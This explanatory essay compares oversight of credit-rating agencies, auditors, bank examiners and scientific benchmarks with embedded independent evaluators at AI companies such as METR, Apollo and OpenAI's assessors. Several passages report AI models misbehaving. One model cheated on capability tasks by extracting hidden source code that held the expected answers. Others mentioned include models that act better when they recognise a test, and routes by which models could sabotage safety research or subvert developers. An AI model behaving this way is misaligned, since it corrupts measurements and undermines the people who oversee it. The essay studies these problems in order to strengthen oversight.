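Closer oversight has lasted, although the agencies still break the rules. The SEC's February 2024 report listed 28 deficiencies, including nine failures to deal properly with conflicts of interest. Examiners may find more deficiencies as they learn where to look, so the count is not evidence that compliance has worsened.

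The provision on fraud lawsuits is weaker than it sounds. Investors can now show that an agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a bond properly, instead of having to show that it knew its rating was misleading or recklessly ignored the truth. Manns points out that an agency can protect itself by documenting its checks or having someone else verify the facts. The provision therefore discourages the pre-crisis habit of rating bonds with almost no investigation, but an agency can still investigate a bond thoroughly and give it an inflated grade.

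### Rule 436(g) and the temporary waiver

An issuer that sells bonds to the public normally files a registration statement with the SEC. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue accountants and other experts over material misstatements in the parts of that statement they agreed to stand behind. The expert then has to show reasonable grounds for believing those parts were accurate. SEC Rule 436(g) exempted the large rating agencies, so an issuer could quote a rating in the statement without making the agency liable for it.

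Dodd-Frank cancelled Rule 436(g) from 22 July 2010, so an issuer that quoted a rating now needed the agency's consent to be named as an expert. The agencies refused to give it. Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out. Issuers of asset-backed bonds, which are backed by loans such as mortgages or car loans, could not, because another SEC rule required them to disclose any rating on which the sale depended.

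The market stalled almost immediately. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* describes how Ford's finance company reportedly pulled a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans after S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from public offering documents. SEC staff responded on 22 July with a no-action letter, which said they would not recommend enforcement against issuers of asset-backed bonds that omitted the ratings. Ford then went ahead with its sale.

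The first letter covered only sales that began before 24 January 2011, but on 23 November 2010 the staff extended it "pending further notice". The SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) explains that the agencies still would not consent, so without the waiver nobody could sell asset-backed bonds through a registered offering, and investors would lose the protections of registration. It adds that the staff wanted time to finish the other rules Dodd-Frank required.

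In July 2011 a House committee voted to restore Rule 436(g). Brookings reports that Congress later repealed the liability provision, but according to Manns, the bill Brookings cites received only that committee vote. The waiver was still in effect in April 2024, more than 13 years after staff introduced it as a six-month measure. The SEC's *Concept Release* (2025) opened a review of the rules for asset-backed bonds. Its stated subjects are data on individual mortgages and the definition of "asset-backed security", and do not include liability for ratings.

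In Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022), campaigners and academics argued that the waiver in the SEC staff's no-action letter contradicts the plain language of the law. Their argument is stronger on what Congress intended than on the wording. Section 939G cancelled the exemption, which remains cancelled, and the staff waived only the SEC's own requirement to disclose the rating. But the waiver has much the same effect as restoring the exemption, because an agency whose rating never appears in the registration statement faces no expert liability for it.

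A short waiver was easy to defend in July 2010, when the alternative was a frozen market, but an indefinite one left the agencies with no reason to change their position. The reform was fundamentally weak because Congress made liability depend on the agencies' consent, and the three that dominated the market could all refuse together. Congress could have removed that veto by attaching liability to publishing a rating. The agencies would probably have challenged such a law in court, since they have long argued that ratings are opinions and therefore protected speech.

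### The board that would have chosen the agencies

Section 939F directly addressed who chooses the rating agency. It grew out of a proposal by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker for a board that would assign an agency to each new structured bond. The issuer would still have paid, but an agency could no longer have won work by giving generous ratings.

The SEC's staff published the required study in December 2012, and the SEC held a public discussion the following year but then took no further action. Staff had concluded that random assignment might reduce the conflict of interest, but that issuers could still shop for additional ratings and use those to sell the bond. This weakens the plan but doesn't defeat it, because investors would still have one rating that the issuer had not chosen, and a large difference between that rating and the others would be a warning.

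Manns saw a harder problem in how the board would judge the agencies. Sending every agency an equal share of the work would reward the careless ones. The board could reward accuracy instead, but accuracy is hard to measure because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating. Agencies might also start copying one another, because an agency that makes the same mistake as all its rivals does not fall behind them. Brookings considered these difficulties manageable. It favoured random assignment for structured bonds only, with an organization that would assess each agency's abilities and set its fees. Random assignment has worked in an experiment with environmental auditors.

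Sources disagree on whether section 939F required the SEC to act. Dimitrov and colleagues say it instructed the SEC to establish a system, while the Congressional Research Service says it permitted the SEC to do so. Either way, no issuer or agency stood to lose business if the board was never created. In 2020 an SEC advisory subcommittee suggested a milder change, in which bondholders would vote to approve the agency the issuer had picked.

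Another check on ratings shopping is the SEC's requirement for disclosures meant to let agencies that the issuer did not hire produce their own ratings. According to Ivey (2025), in *SEC Asked to Rescind Disclosures for Unsolicited Ratings*, three financial trade groups asked the SEC in November 2025 to scrap the disclosures, saying the requirements had harmed the market for bonds backed by commercial mortgages.

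### Taking ratings out of federal rules

Section 939A dealt with the demand for inflated ratings. *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian, 2016) describes evidence that investors valued ratings partly for the regulatory relief they brought. After the SEC recognized DBRS in 2003, for example, bonds rose in price if DBRS rated them higher than other agencies did and the higher rating reduced regulatory requirements. A Moody's executive had warned in 1995 that issuers were paying for "a license from a government" instead of credibility with investors.

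Federal agencies had to find substitutes for ratings, and each had drawbacks. Bank regulators replaced some ratings with written definitions of a creditworthy bond, which banks apply themselves. The earlier international standard had sorted corporate bonds into four levels of risk, but the new American rules put them all in one, so a bank gains no capital advantage by holding the safest bonds. For structured bonds, regulators supplied a formula that counts loans at least 90 days overdue, so it reacts only after borrowers have stopped paying.

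The SEC adopted what it called its final step in June 2023, almost 13 years after the law passed. Unlike the liability provision, this one needed no cooperation from the rating agencies, and the SEC could complete it one rule at a time. But the Federal Reserve departed from the principle in the emergency of early 2020, when it set up lending programmes for companies and required borrowers to have investment-grade ratings from major agencies.

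Removing the references also did little to reduce the market's reliance on ratings, at least at first. Manns found in 2013 that most bonds still needed a rating in practice because investors had grown used to ratings.

### Why stricter ratings were not more accurate

Dimitrov and colleagues tested whether the threat of punishment improved ratings. They compared rating announcements made before and after Dodd-Frank, using 26,625 announcements from January 2006 to May 2012 for bonds of American companies outside finance. If the law had made agencies more careful, their ratings should have become more informative. But agencies could also protect themselves by rating every company lower, because they might be sued if a highly rated company defaulted, whereas hardly anyone would sue because a company with a junk rating had survived.

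They seem to have done so. For companies with similar finances, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the law. The odds of a false warning, defined as a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.023% around a downgrade before the law and 0.654% after it. The fall in share prices shrank from 2.461% to 1.248%, although that difference was significant only at the 10% level.

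In the unadjusted figures, false warnings instead fell, from 44.8% of announcements to 39.2%, because companies became healthier as the economy recovered. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the researchers accounted for that recovery. They found that agencies also became stricter after the 2001 recession, possibly because regulators and investors scrutinized them more closely once Enron and WorldCom had collapsed. But only the change after Dodd-Frank was concentrated in industries where Fitch was weak and where Moody's and S&P had the most valuable reputations to protect. In those industries the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold.

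A stricter rating can carry less information. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bonds will default, and an agency rates 200 as junk, including 18 of those 20. The agency then becomes more cautious and downgrades another 100 borderline bonds to junk, which catches one more default.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds rated junk | 200 | 300 |
| Defaults among them | 18 | 19 |
| False warnings | 182 | 281 |
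| Default rate among junk bonds | 9.0% | 6.3% |

A junk rating is now a weaker sign that a bond will default. The change would still be worthwhile if missing one default did more harm than 99 false warnings, but the agency has not become better at telling good bonds from bad. That would take better analysis, which might let it catch all 20 defaults while still rating only 200 bonds as junk. If evaluators of AI models were penalized only for missing dangers, they would have a similar reason to flag harmless models.

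But the false-warning test could hardly have shown a benefit from Dodd-Frank. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year of its rating, before or after the law, so there were no missed defaults for stricter grading to prevent. Since few junk bonds default within a year, counting false warnings is almost the same as counting junk ratings. The weaker market reaction is better evidence that information was lost. Corporate ratings had also held up fairly well in the crisis, and Dimitrov and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to structured bonds, whose ratings had been the most inflated.

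### Private ratings of insurers' bonds

Section 939A applies only to federal agencies, but the states regulate insurance. They coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which still uses ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against many of its bonds. If a bond has no rating, NAIC analysts assess it. An increasingly popular alternative is a private letter rating, which the rating agency does not publish. The seller wants a high rating to attract insurers, and the insurer wants one to reduce its capital requirement, so making the insurer pay for the rating would not remove the conflict of interest.

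American life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, when they made up 12.2% of the insurers' bond portfolios. Small agencies account for much of the growth. They rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 in 2019, while the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 in each year, according to International Monetary Fund figures reported by Institutional Investor.

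The NAIC found signs of rating inflation in 109 securities that moved from its own analysts' assessment to a private rating in 2023. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported that about 97% received a better grade, with an average improvement of 2.74 notches. The improvement averaged 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*.

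These securities are a poor guide to the whole market. KBRA, a rating agency that issues private ratings, objected that they were only 109 of 8,152. More seriously, an insurer has the most reason to switch when it expects a better grade, so the sample would show a gap even if private ratings were accurate on average. The sample is therefore better evidence of ratings shopping than of general inflation in private ratings.

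The NAIC (2025) removed the report from its website in May 2025, saying that it needed editing to clarify the analysis and that readers could misconstrue it. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* attributes the withdrawal to a backlash from private investment firms and newer rating agencies. Both accounts could be true. The NAIC could have answered the statistical objections by keeping the figures available with a warning about the sample.

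Two studies from May 2026 have since found rating inflation by other methods. Li, Oh and Ricciardi at Columbia Business School compared privately and publicly rated bonds with the same regulatory grade. Insurers were about twice as likely to write down the privately rated bonds for credit losses, yet agencies downgraded these bonds less often. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) compared bonds from the same issuer and also found that private ratings were inflated. They found that insurers had shifted towards privately rated bonds after a reform of their capital rules. The reform appeared to make insurers' portfolios safer, but much of that improvement disappeared once the researchers corrected for the inflated ratings.

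KBRA's Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) dispute the Columbia study. They argue that a write-down is an accounting decision rather than a default, and that the study counts a one-dollar loss the same as a loss of millions. They add that the strongest evidence concerns junk bonds, which make up only about 10% of private letter ratings, yet the study estimates missing capital by lowering every private rating by two notches. That estimate is about $4 billion, or roughly 0.5% of the industry's capital.

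KBRA's objection to the capital estimate is reasonable, even though KBRA earns money from these ratings. Its other points are weaker. If insurers apply the same accounting rules to both kinds of bond, a doubled rate of write-downs is still a warning, even if the size of each loss is unknown. And even if the total shortfall for the industry is small, it could be large at a few insurers that rely heavily on private ratings.

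The NAIC has given its analysts the power to challenge a rating. It adopted the change in August 2024 and planned to start in January 2026, but then delayed it, according to KBRA's *Private Credit*. The power was in effect by summer 2026, according to minutes of a NAIC meeting held then. The analysts also need to know how an agency reached its grade, and many insurers have not supplied that information. In August 2025 the NAIC reported that "a very large number" of private ratings had lacked the required explanatory report at the end of 2024. It proposed checking for the reports daily and ending the automatic use of a bond's rating if its report was missing.

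This is a more structural reform than most of Dodd-Frank's, because neither the issuer nor the insurer chooses the second assessor. But according to JD Supra's *Private Credit Fund Investments*, the analysts can override a rating only if it differs from their own assessment by at least three notches. An agency could therefore inflate a rating by two notches without giving them grounds to override it. The average gap in the NAIC's withdrawn report was 2.74 notches, which is below that threshold.

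## Independent evaluators: who chooses, who pays and who publishes

Neither the seller of a bond nor the insurer that buys it chooses the insurance regulators' analysts, but independence involves more than who chooses. Five questions bring out its parts, and an evaluator may do well on some and badly on others:

- Who selects the evaluator? A company that can choose will tend to choose a lenient one.
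- Who pays? An evaluator that depends on a fee has a reason to please whoever pays it.
- What may the evaluator see? Someone who tests only the finished product can miss what went wrong while the company was building it.
- Who controls publication? A company with a veto can suppress a bad report, and one that can remove the evidence can make any report impossible to check.
- Who can end the arrangement? An evaluator who could lose access next month has to stay on good terms with the company.

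Selection, payment and dismissal affect the same calculation. Suppose an evaluator has found something bad. Reporting it raises the chance of losing the client by d, and the client's future business is worth V. Hiding it carries a chance q of exposure, which would cost the evaluator S in fines or lost licences. Honesty pays only if

qS ≥ dV

With invented figures of 0.5 for d, 100 for V, 0.05 for q and 300 for S, honesty costs the evaluator 50 and lying costs 15. A reformer could have someone else assign evaluators, which reduces d to zero, or re-check a fifth of the reports, which raises q to 0.2 and the cost of lying to 60. In this example, either change would make honesty cost less than lying.

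### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private environmental auditors since the 1990s. The auditors measure air and water pollution and report to the state's pollution regulator, but each plant used to choose its own auditor and pay the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

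Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' also earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Their readings bunched just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

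The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions were normally distributed, that would move the median plant to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate figures. The auditors' honesty mattered because a regulator with power over the plants read their reports.

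Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement evidently came from changed incentives rather than from selecting more honest auditors.

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot show which component produced the effect, and the 80% figure might not hold for only part of the package. The higher fee may also have mattered on its own, because an auditor who is paid less than a measurement costs has a reason to invent the result. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. That is the cheapest part to maintain, since it needs only a list and a lottery, while re-checks cost money every year. But random assignment alone would leave q low, and an auditor with nothing to fear from reporting either result might not measure at all.

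### Tests that have run for decades

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, has tested text-search systems since 1992 and face recognition since 2000. For the face tests, developers submit their software and NIST runs it on its own computers, with photographs the developers never see. This avoids the leak that occurs when an evaluator has to send secret questions to a developer's servers. NIST also limits how often a developer may submit, so nobody can enter dozens of variants and advertise the one that scored highest by luck.

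NIST publishes results that developers dislike. In 2019 it reported on 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Developers kept submitting algorithms because buyers look at the scores, so a developer would lose more by staying away than by getting a mediocre result.

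CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, tests something harder. A protein is a chain of smaller units that folds into a particular shape, and CASP's entrants try to predict the shape from the order of the units. Laboratories that have worked out a shape by experiment, but not yet published it, give the organizers the sequence. Teams send in predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental answer without knowing which team made which. The main score is

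GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of the chain that the prediction places within 1 ångström of its true position (a ten-billionth of a metre), P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with 70%, 90%, 96% and 100% would score 89. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4. Biologists accepted the result quickly, largely because nobody at the company could have seen the answers.

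CASP held 16 rounds between 1994 and 2024, partly because biologists keep determining new protein structures for their own reasons. The organizers can use these as test questions, so they never have to pay people to write new ones, whereas the makers of coding benchmarks do. Entrants also benefit from a contest that their rivals cannot influence.

Funding is the weak point of both. Public money keeps competitors from buying favours, but it makes the test depend on the people who set the budget. In 2025, a year after AlphaFold's developers won a Nobel Prize, *Science* reported that CASP was close to ending because its grant from the US National Institutes of Health was running out. The same year, the White House proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million. Google could easily fund CASP, but it would then be paying the people who evaluate its own entries. Several funders with separate interests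 would be safer than a single agency or company.

### Overseers that a company cannot dismiss

Federal examiners work inside large American banks all year. The regulator picks the examiners, the law gives them access to almost any record, and the bank cannot remove them. Amodei offered this as a precedent for placing evaluators inside AI companies.

Examiners have still often been too gentle. After the financial crisis, an internal review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the Columbia professor David Beim, found that staff deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. She said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflicts of interest and that she was fired for refusing. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed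 her lawsuit on legal grounds.

The record at Wells Fargo is less disputed. In 2017, after the bank's staff had opened accounts that customers never asked for, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency reviewed its own supervision of the bank. Its resident examiners had full access, and through it they knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints over sales incentives in January 2010, more than six years before the scandal broke. The review found no sign that the examiners had made the bank explain the complaints.

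Single cases cannot show how common leniency is. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares federal and state examiners who take turns at the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often. The paper attributes the gap mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy and partly to thinner resources, rather than to state regulators' reliance on fees from banks that could switch to a federal charter. It found no evidence that examiners were seeking jobs at the banks. Examiners can therefore be lenient without being corrupt, and rotating them can reveal the leniency.

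Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the work of the accountants who audit companies. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB. Unusually, the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then.

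Inspection seems to improve audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of US-listed companies who could expect a PCAOB inspection with others who could not, because some foreign governments refused to let the inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This is weaker evidence than Gujarat's lottery, because countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways.

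The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and revised its paperwork for some of those audits. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the resulting case with the SEC.

The greater threat has come from politics. Companies cannot dismiss these overseers, but they can lobby the officials who have that power. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to remove PCAOB members at will. The SEC removed the chair in 2021 under a Democratic administration, and another chair left at the SEC chairman's request in 2025 under a Republican one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC. The provision failed only because the Senate's parliamentarian found that it did not qualify for the fast-track budget procedure. The Federal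 Reserve, which supervises banks, announced in October 2025 that it would cut its central supervision staff by about 30%.

### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

AI companies have no such overseers. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has let outside teams test early versions of its models with their own methods. The nonprofit evaluator METR has worked with several developers, and its terms varied widely during 2026.

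| METR's work | The company's power over what METR published |
|---|---|
| Report on four companies' internal AI agents, spring | No approval needed, but a company could withdraw silently beforehand and redact any non-public information |
| Test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misaligned models, October | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
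| Terms for the embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | No veto, but redactions in set categories |

METR openly described the older terms. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI did not use this power to change any conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR explained that it had designed the silent exit partly to preserve good relations with the companies. It also said that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor especially relevant.

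Anthropic announced the new terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The fullest account of them is a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors. The six may not share what they learn with the rest of METR.

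They can publish their analysis of risks, incidents and safeguards without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set beforehand, but it makes the final decision about what falls into them. METR may then tell the public what access and information it had. If Anthropic applied a category too broadly, outsiders would learn of it only through such a statement.

Set beside a resident bank examiner, the arrangements at the two largest developers look like this:

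| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | The regulator, from compulsory fees or its own income | METR's donors, with free use of Anthropic's models | METR takes no payment |
| What may they see? | Almost any record | About what the company's risk team sees | Material that OpenAI agrees to share for each project |
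| Who controls publication? | The law keeps most findings secret | METR, subject to redactions | Each assessor, subject to redactions and delays |
| Who can end it? | The regulator or legislators | Anthropic | OpenAI |

METR does better than a bank examiner on publication, since depositors never read their bank's examination report, but it does far worse on selection and dismissal.

METR's finances protect its independence fairly well. It refuses payment for its risk assessments and announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need any one company's fee. It still needs access, which only the company can supply. Anthropic's other evaluators are less protected. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, according to 春夏冬. Anthropic says it would prefer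 a pooled or government fund, but neither exists.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations had proposed stricter rules in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the company, a condition Accenture would probably struggle to meet. They also asked for funding that continues after an unflattering result, protection against retaliatory lawsuits, direct contact with the company's board, and a time limit on the redaction process.

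### What METR found and what readers could check

METR's review, published on 20 October, shows why access to unpublished material matters. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) was low in July. METR agreed, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. The private version of Anthropic's report contained real examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR judged that two routes to sabotage of safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public text implied. It recommended that Anthropic release four of the withheld items. Anthropic had a veto over the review but did not use it.

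A second assessment, METR's study of how much AI sped up Anthropic's research from August to October, was less useful to readers. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

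With a range that wide, readers need to see the evidence. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the terms it announced in October. The work began two months before that announcement, so it may have run under an older agreement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could also decline individual requests. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

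Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the missing evidence. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

That reason is plausible, since Amodei wants the industry to slow down and publishing a recipe for faster research would speed it up. But a company protecting its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell which motive is at work without seeing the material.

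The public did learn something it would otherwise have missed. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two, but according to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". An evaluator without access to the private version would have seen only the more reassuring statement. METR was able to publish its doubts about Anthropic's estimate five days before the company declared that it had met the threshold.

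### OpenAI's September pledge and November terms

In September Amodei pledged "ongoing, employee-like access" for evaluators who would check whether his company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

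The difference is mostly in scope. OpenAI gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs. METR's first project covers misbehaviour in one very large training run. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the project excludes incidents elsewhere in the company. Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. The interpretability company Goodfire will look inside models during training, mainly to inform OpenAI's researchers. The fourth assessor is Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory.

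Apollo's terms are described in the most detail. It will examine the claims that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would reveal the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

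A potentially more restrictive clause bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an employee described a skipped safety test, Apollo could investigate but could not report the claim on the employee's word alone. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it can also request delays to publication. OpenAI might have replaced the model after a delay of some months, whereas the same delay would matter little for a bond or a drug.

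Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work. Such work may be useful to OpenAI, but it provides little independent scrutiny of the company.

In OpenAI's favour, it called this a first phase and brought in four organizations at once, while Anthropic has only one at its highest level of access. The open letter had asked for several evaluators with different expertise. OpenAI also presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which they plausibly do, but its announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Whether this is erosion or a slow start depends on whether OpenAI goes beyond the November terms.

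### The White House Accord's auditors

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that includes working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In December, six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

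Deadlines make the pledge easier to check than the vague commitments of 2023. Oddly, though, companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled the standards those auditors will presumably apply. And if the companies select and pay the auditors themselves, as "hire" suggests, the Accord will copy the arrangement that led to inflated bond ratings and falsified pollution readings in Gujarat. The government could avoid much of this by approving a list of auditors, assigning them by lottery and paying them from a common levy on the companies. Unlike the board Congress once considered for credit ratings, it would have only six clients to assign, but it would still need enough competent auditors to hold a lottery.

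### Why evaluators want to be inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding external evaluators in AI companies. Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, with the model having access to the company's code and the training of its next model. Much of the danger also depends on things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs, or what staff do when they see something alarming. And a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual.

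Apollo points to an incident involving Hugging Face earlier in the year, which METR later investigated. The behaviour behind it arose well before the final version, so a test at release could not have caught it. A test of the released model would also have missed that Anthropic left bioweapon filters off its contractor platforms for eleven months, because the filters were working on the released model.

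Apollo had an interest in the conclusion, because it is paid for this kind of work and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo. Nuclear and bank regulators put inspectors on site for much the same reason: a finished report comes too late and leaves out how people behave.

Apollo Research has also argued that outside teams can pool rare expertise in detecting deceptive models and use it at several companies. It adds that this works only if such assessments become the norm, rather than a deal with one cooperative developer, since the most careless company would be the last to volunteer.

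### Objections to the present arrangements

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The newsletter appeared a month before Anthropic published its terms, but most of its points still apply. Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has because the arrangement is voluntary, whereas a bank that expelled its examiners would be breaking the law.

Publicity partly solves this problem. Anthropic has publicly announced that METR's team is there, so expelling the team would make news and cost the company some of the reputation it gained by inviting them. This is an improvement on the spring pilot, from which a company could have withdrawn without anyone hearing of it. But reputational rewards tend to fade, and a company could also gradually reduce the team's access without expelling anybody. Only a law would remove the problem, which is presumably why Amodei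 asked for one.

METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Few people understand these systems and most of them know one another, which is the usual reply to this criticism. This explains why the conflict of interest exists but does not remove it.

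METR's published work offers some reassurance, because a captured evaluator would be unlikely to write that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked or that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold. In Gujarat, too, the same auditors reported more honestly once their incentives changed. But engineers also checked those auditors' work, and METR left out some unflattering claims, which suggests that the relationship does have an effect. Evaluators from another country or profession would have fewer friendships with the people they evaluate, but they would take longer to get started.

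Independent evaluators have few staff. Bot Mutiny reports that the study of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. The evaluators worked from records and conversations and did not try the unreleased models. Even six people cannot watch a company that trains and deploys models continuously, but they can choose which records to inspect, and a company that can't predict their choice has some reason to keep all its records in order. METR's new funding should help if METR can find people worth hiring.

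The hardest objection is that evaluators with more access must still decide what counts as evidence. When METR measured the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 if it discarded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. An evaluator who wanted to please a company or alarm the public could have picked one and defended it.

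Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing, because an auditor needs a precise claim to check and companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge whether the evaluator was any good. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

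Anthropic's redactions conflict with this. If a company really cannot release the evidence, a second evaluator with the same access could repeat a random share of the first one's analyses and publish only whether the two agreed. Engineers in Gujarat kept auditors honest this way, and Anthropic would not have to show its competitors anything. The engineers and auditors were measuring the same smoke against the same legal limit, though, an advantage no AI evaluator has yet. Redactions could also expire after a year or so, when the secrets would be worth less.

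## Mandated logs: records made as events happen

Outside evaluators can choose which of a company's records to inspect, but only from those the company has made and kept. A mandated log addresses this problem by requiring someone to record events as they happen, keep the record for a set time and show it to an outsider.

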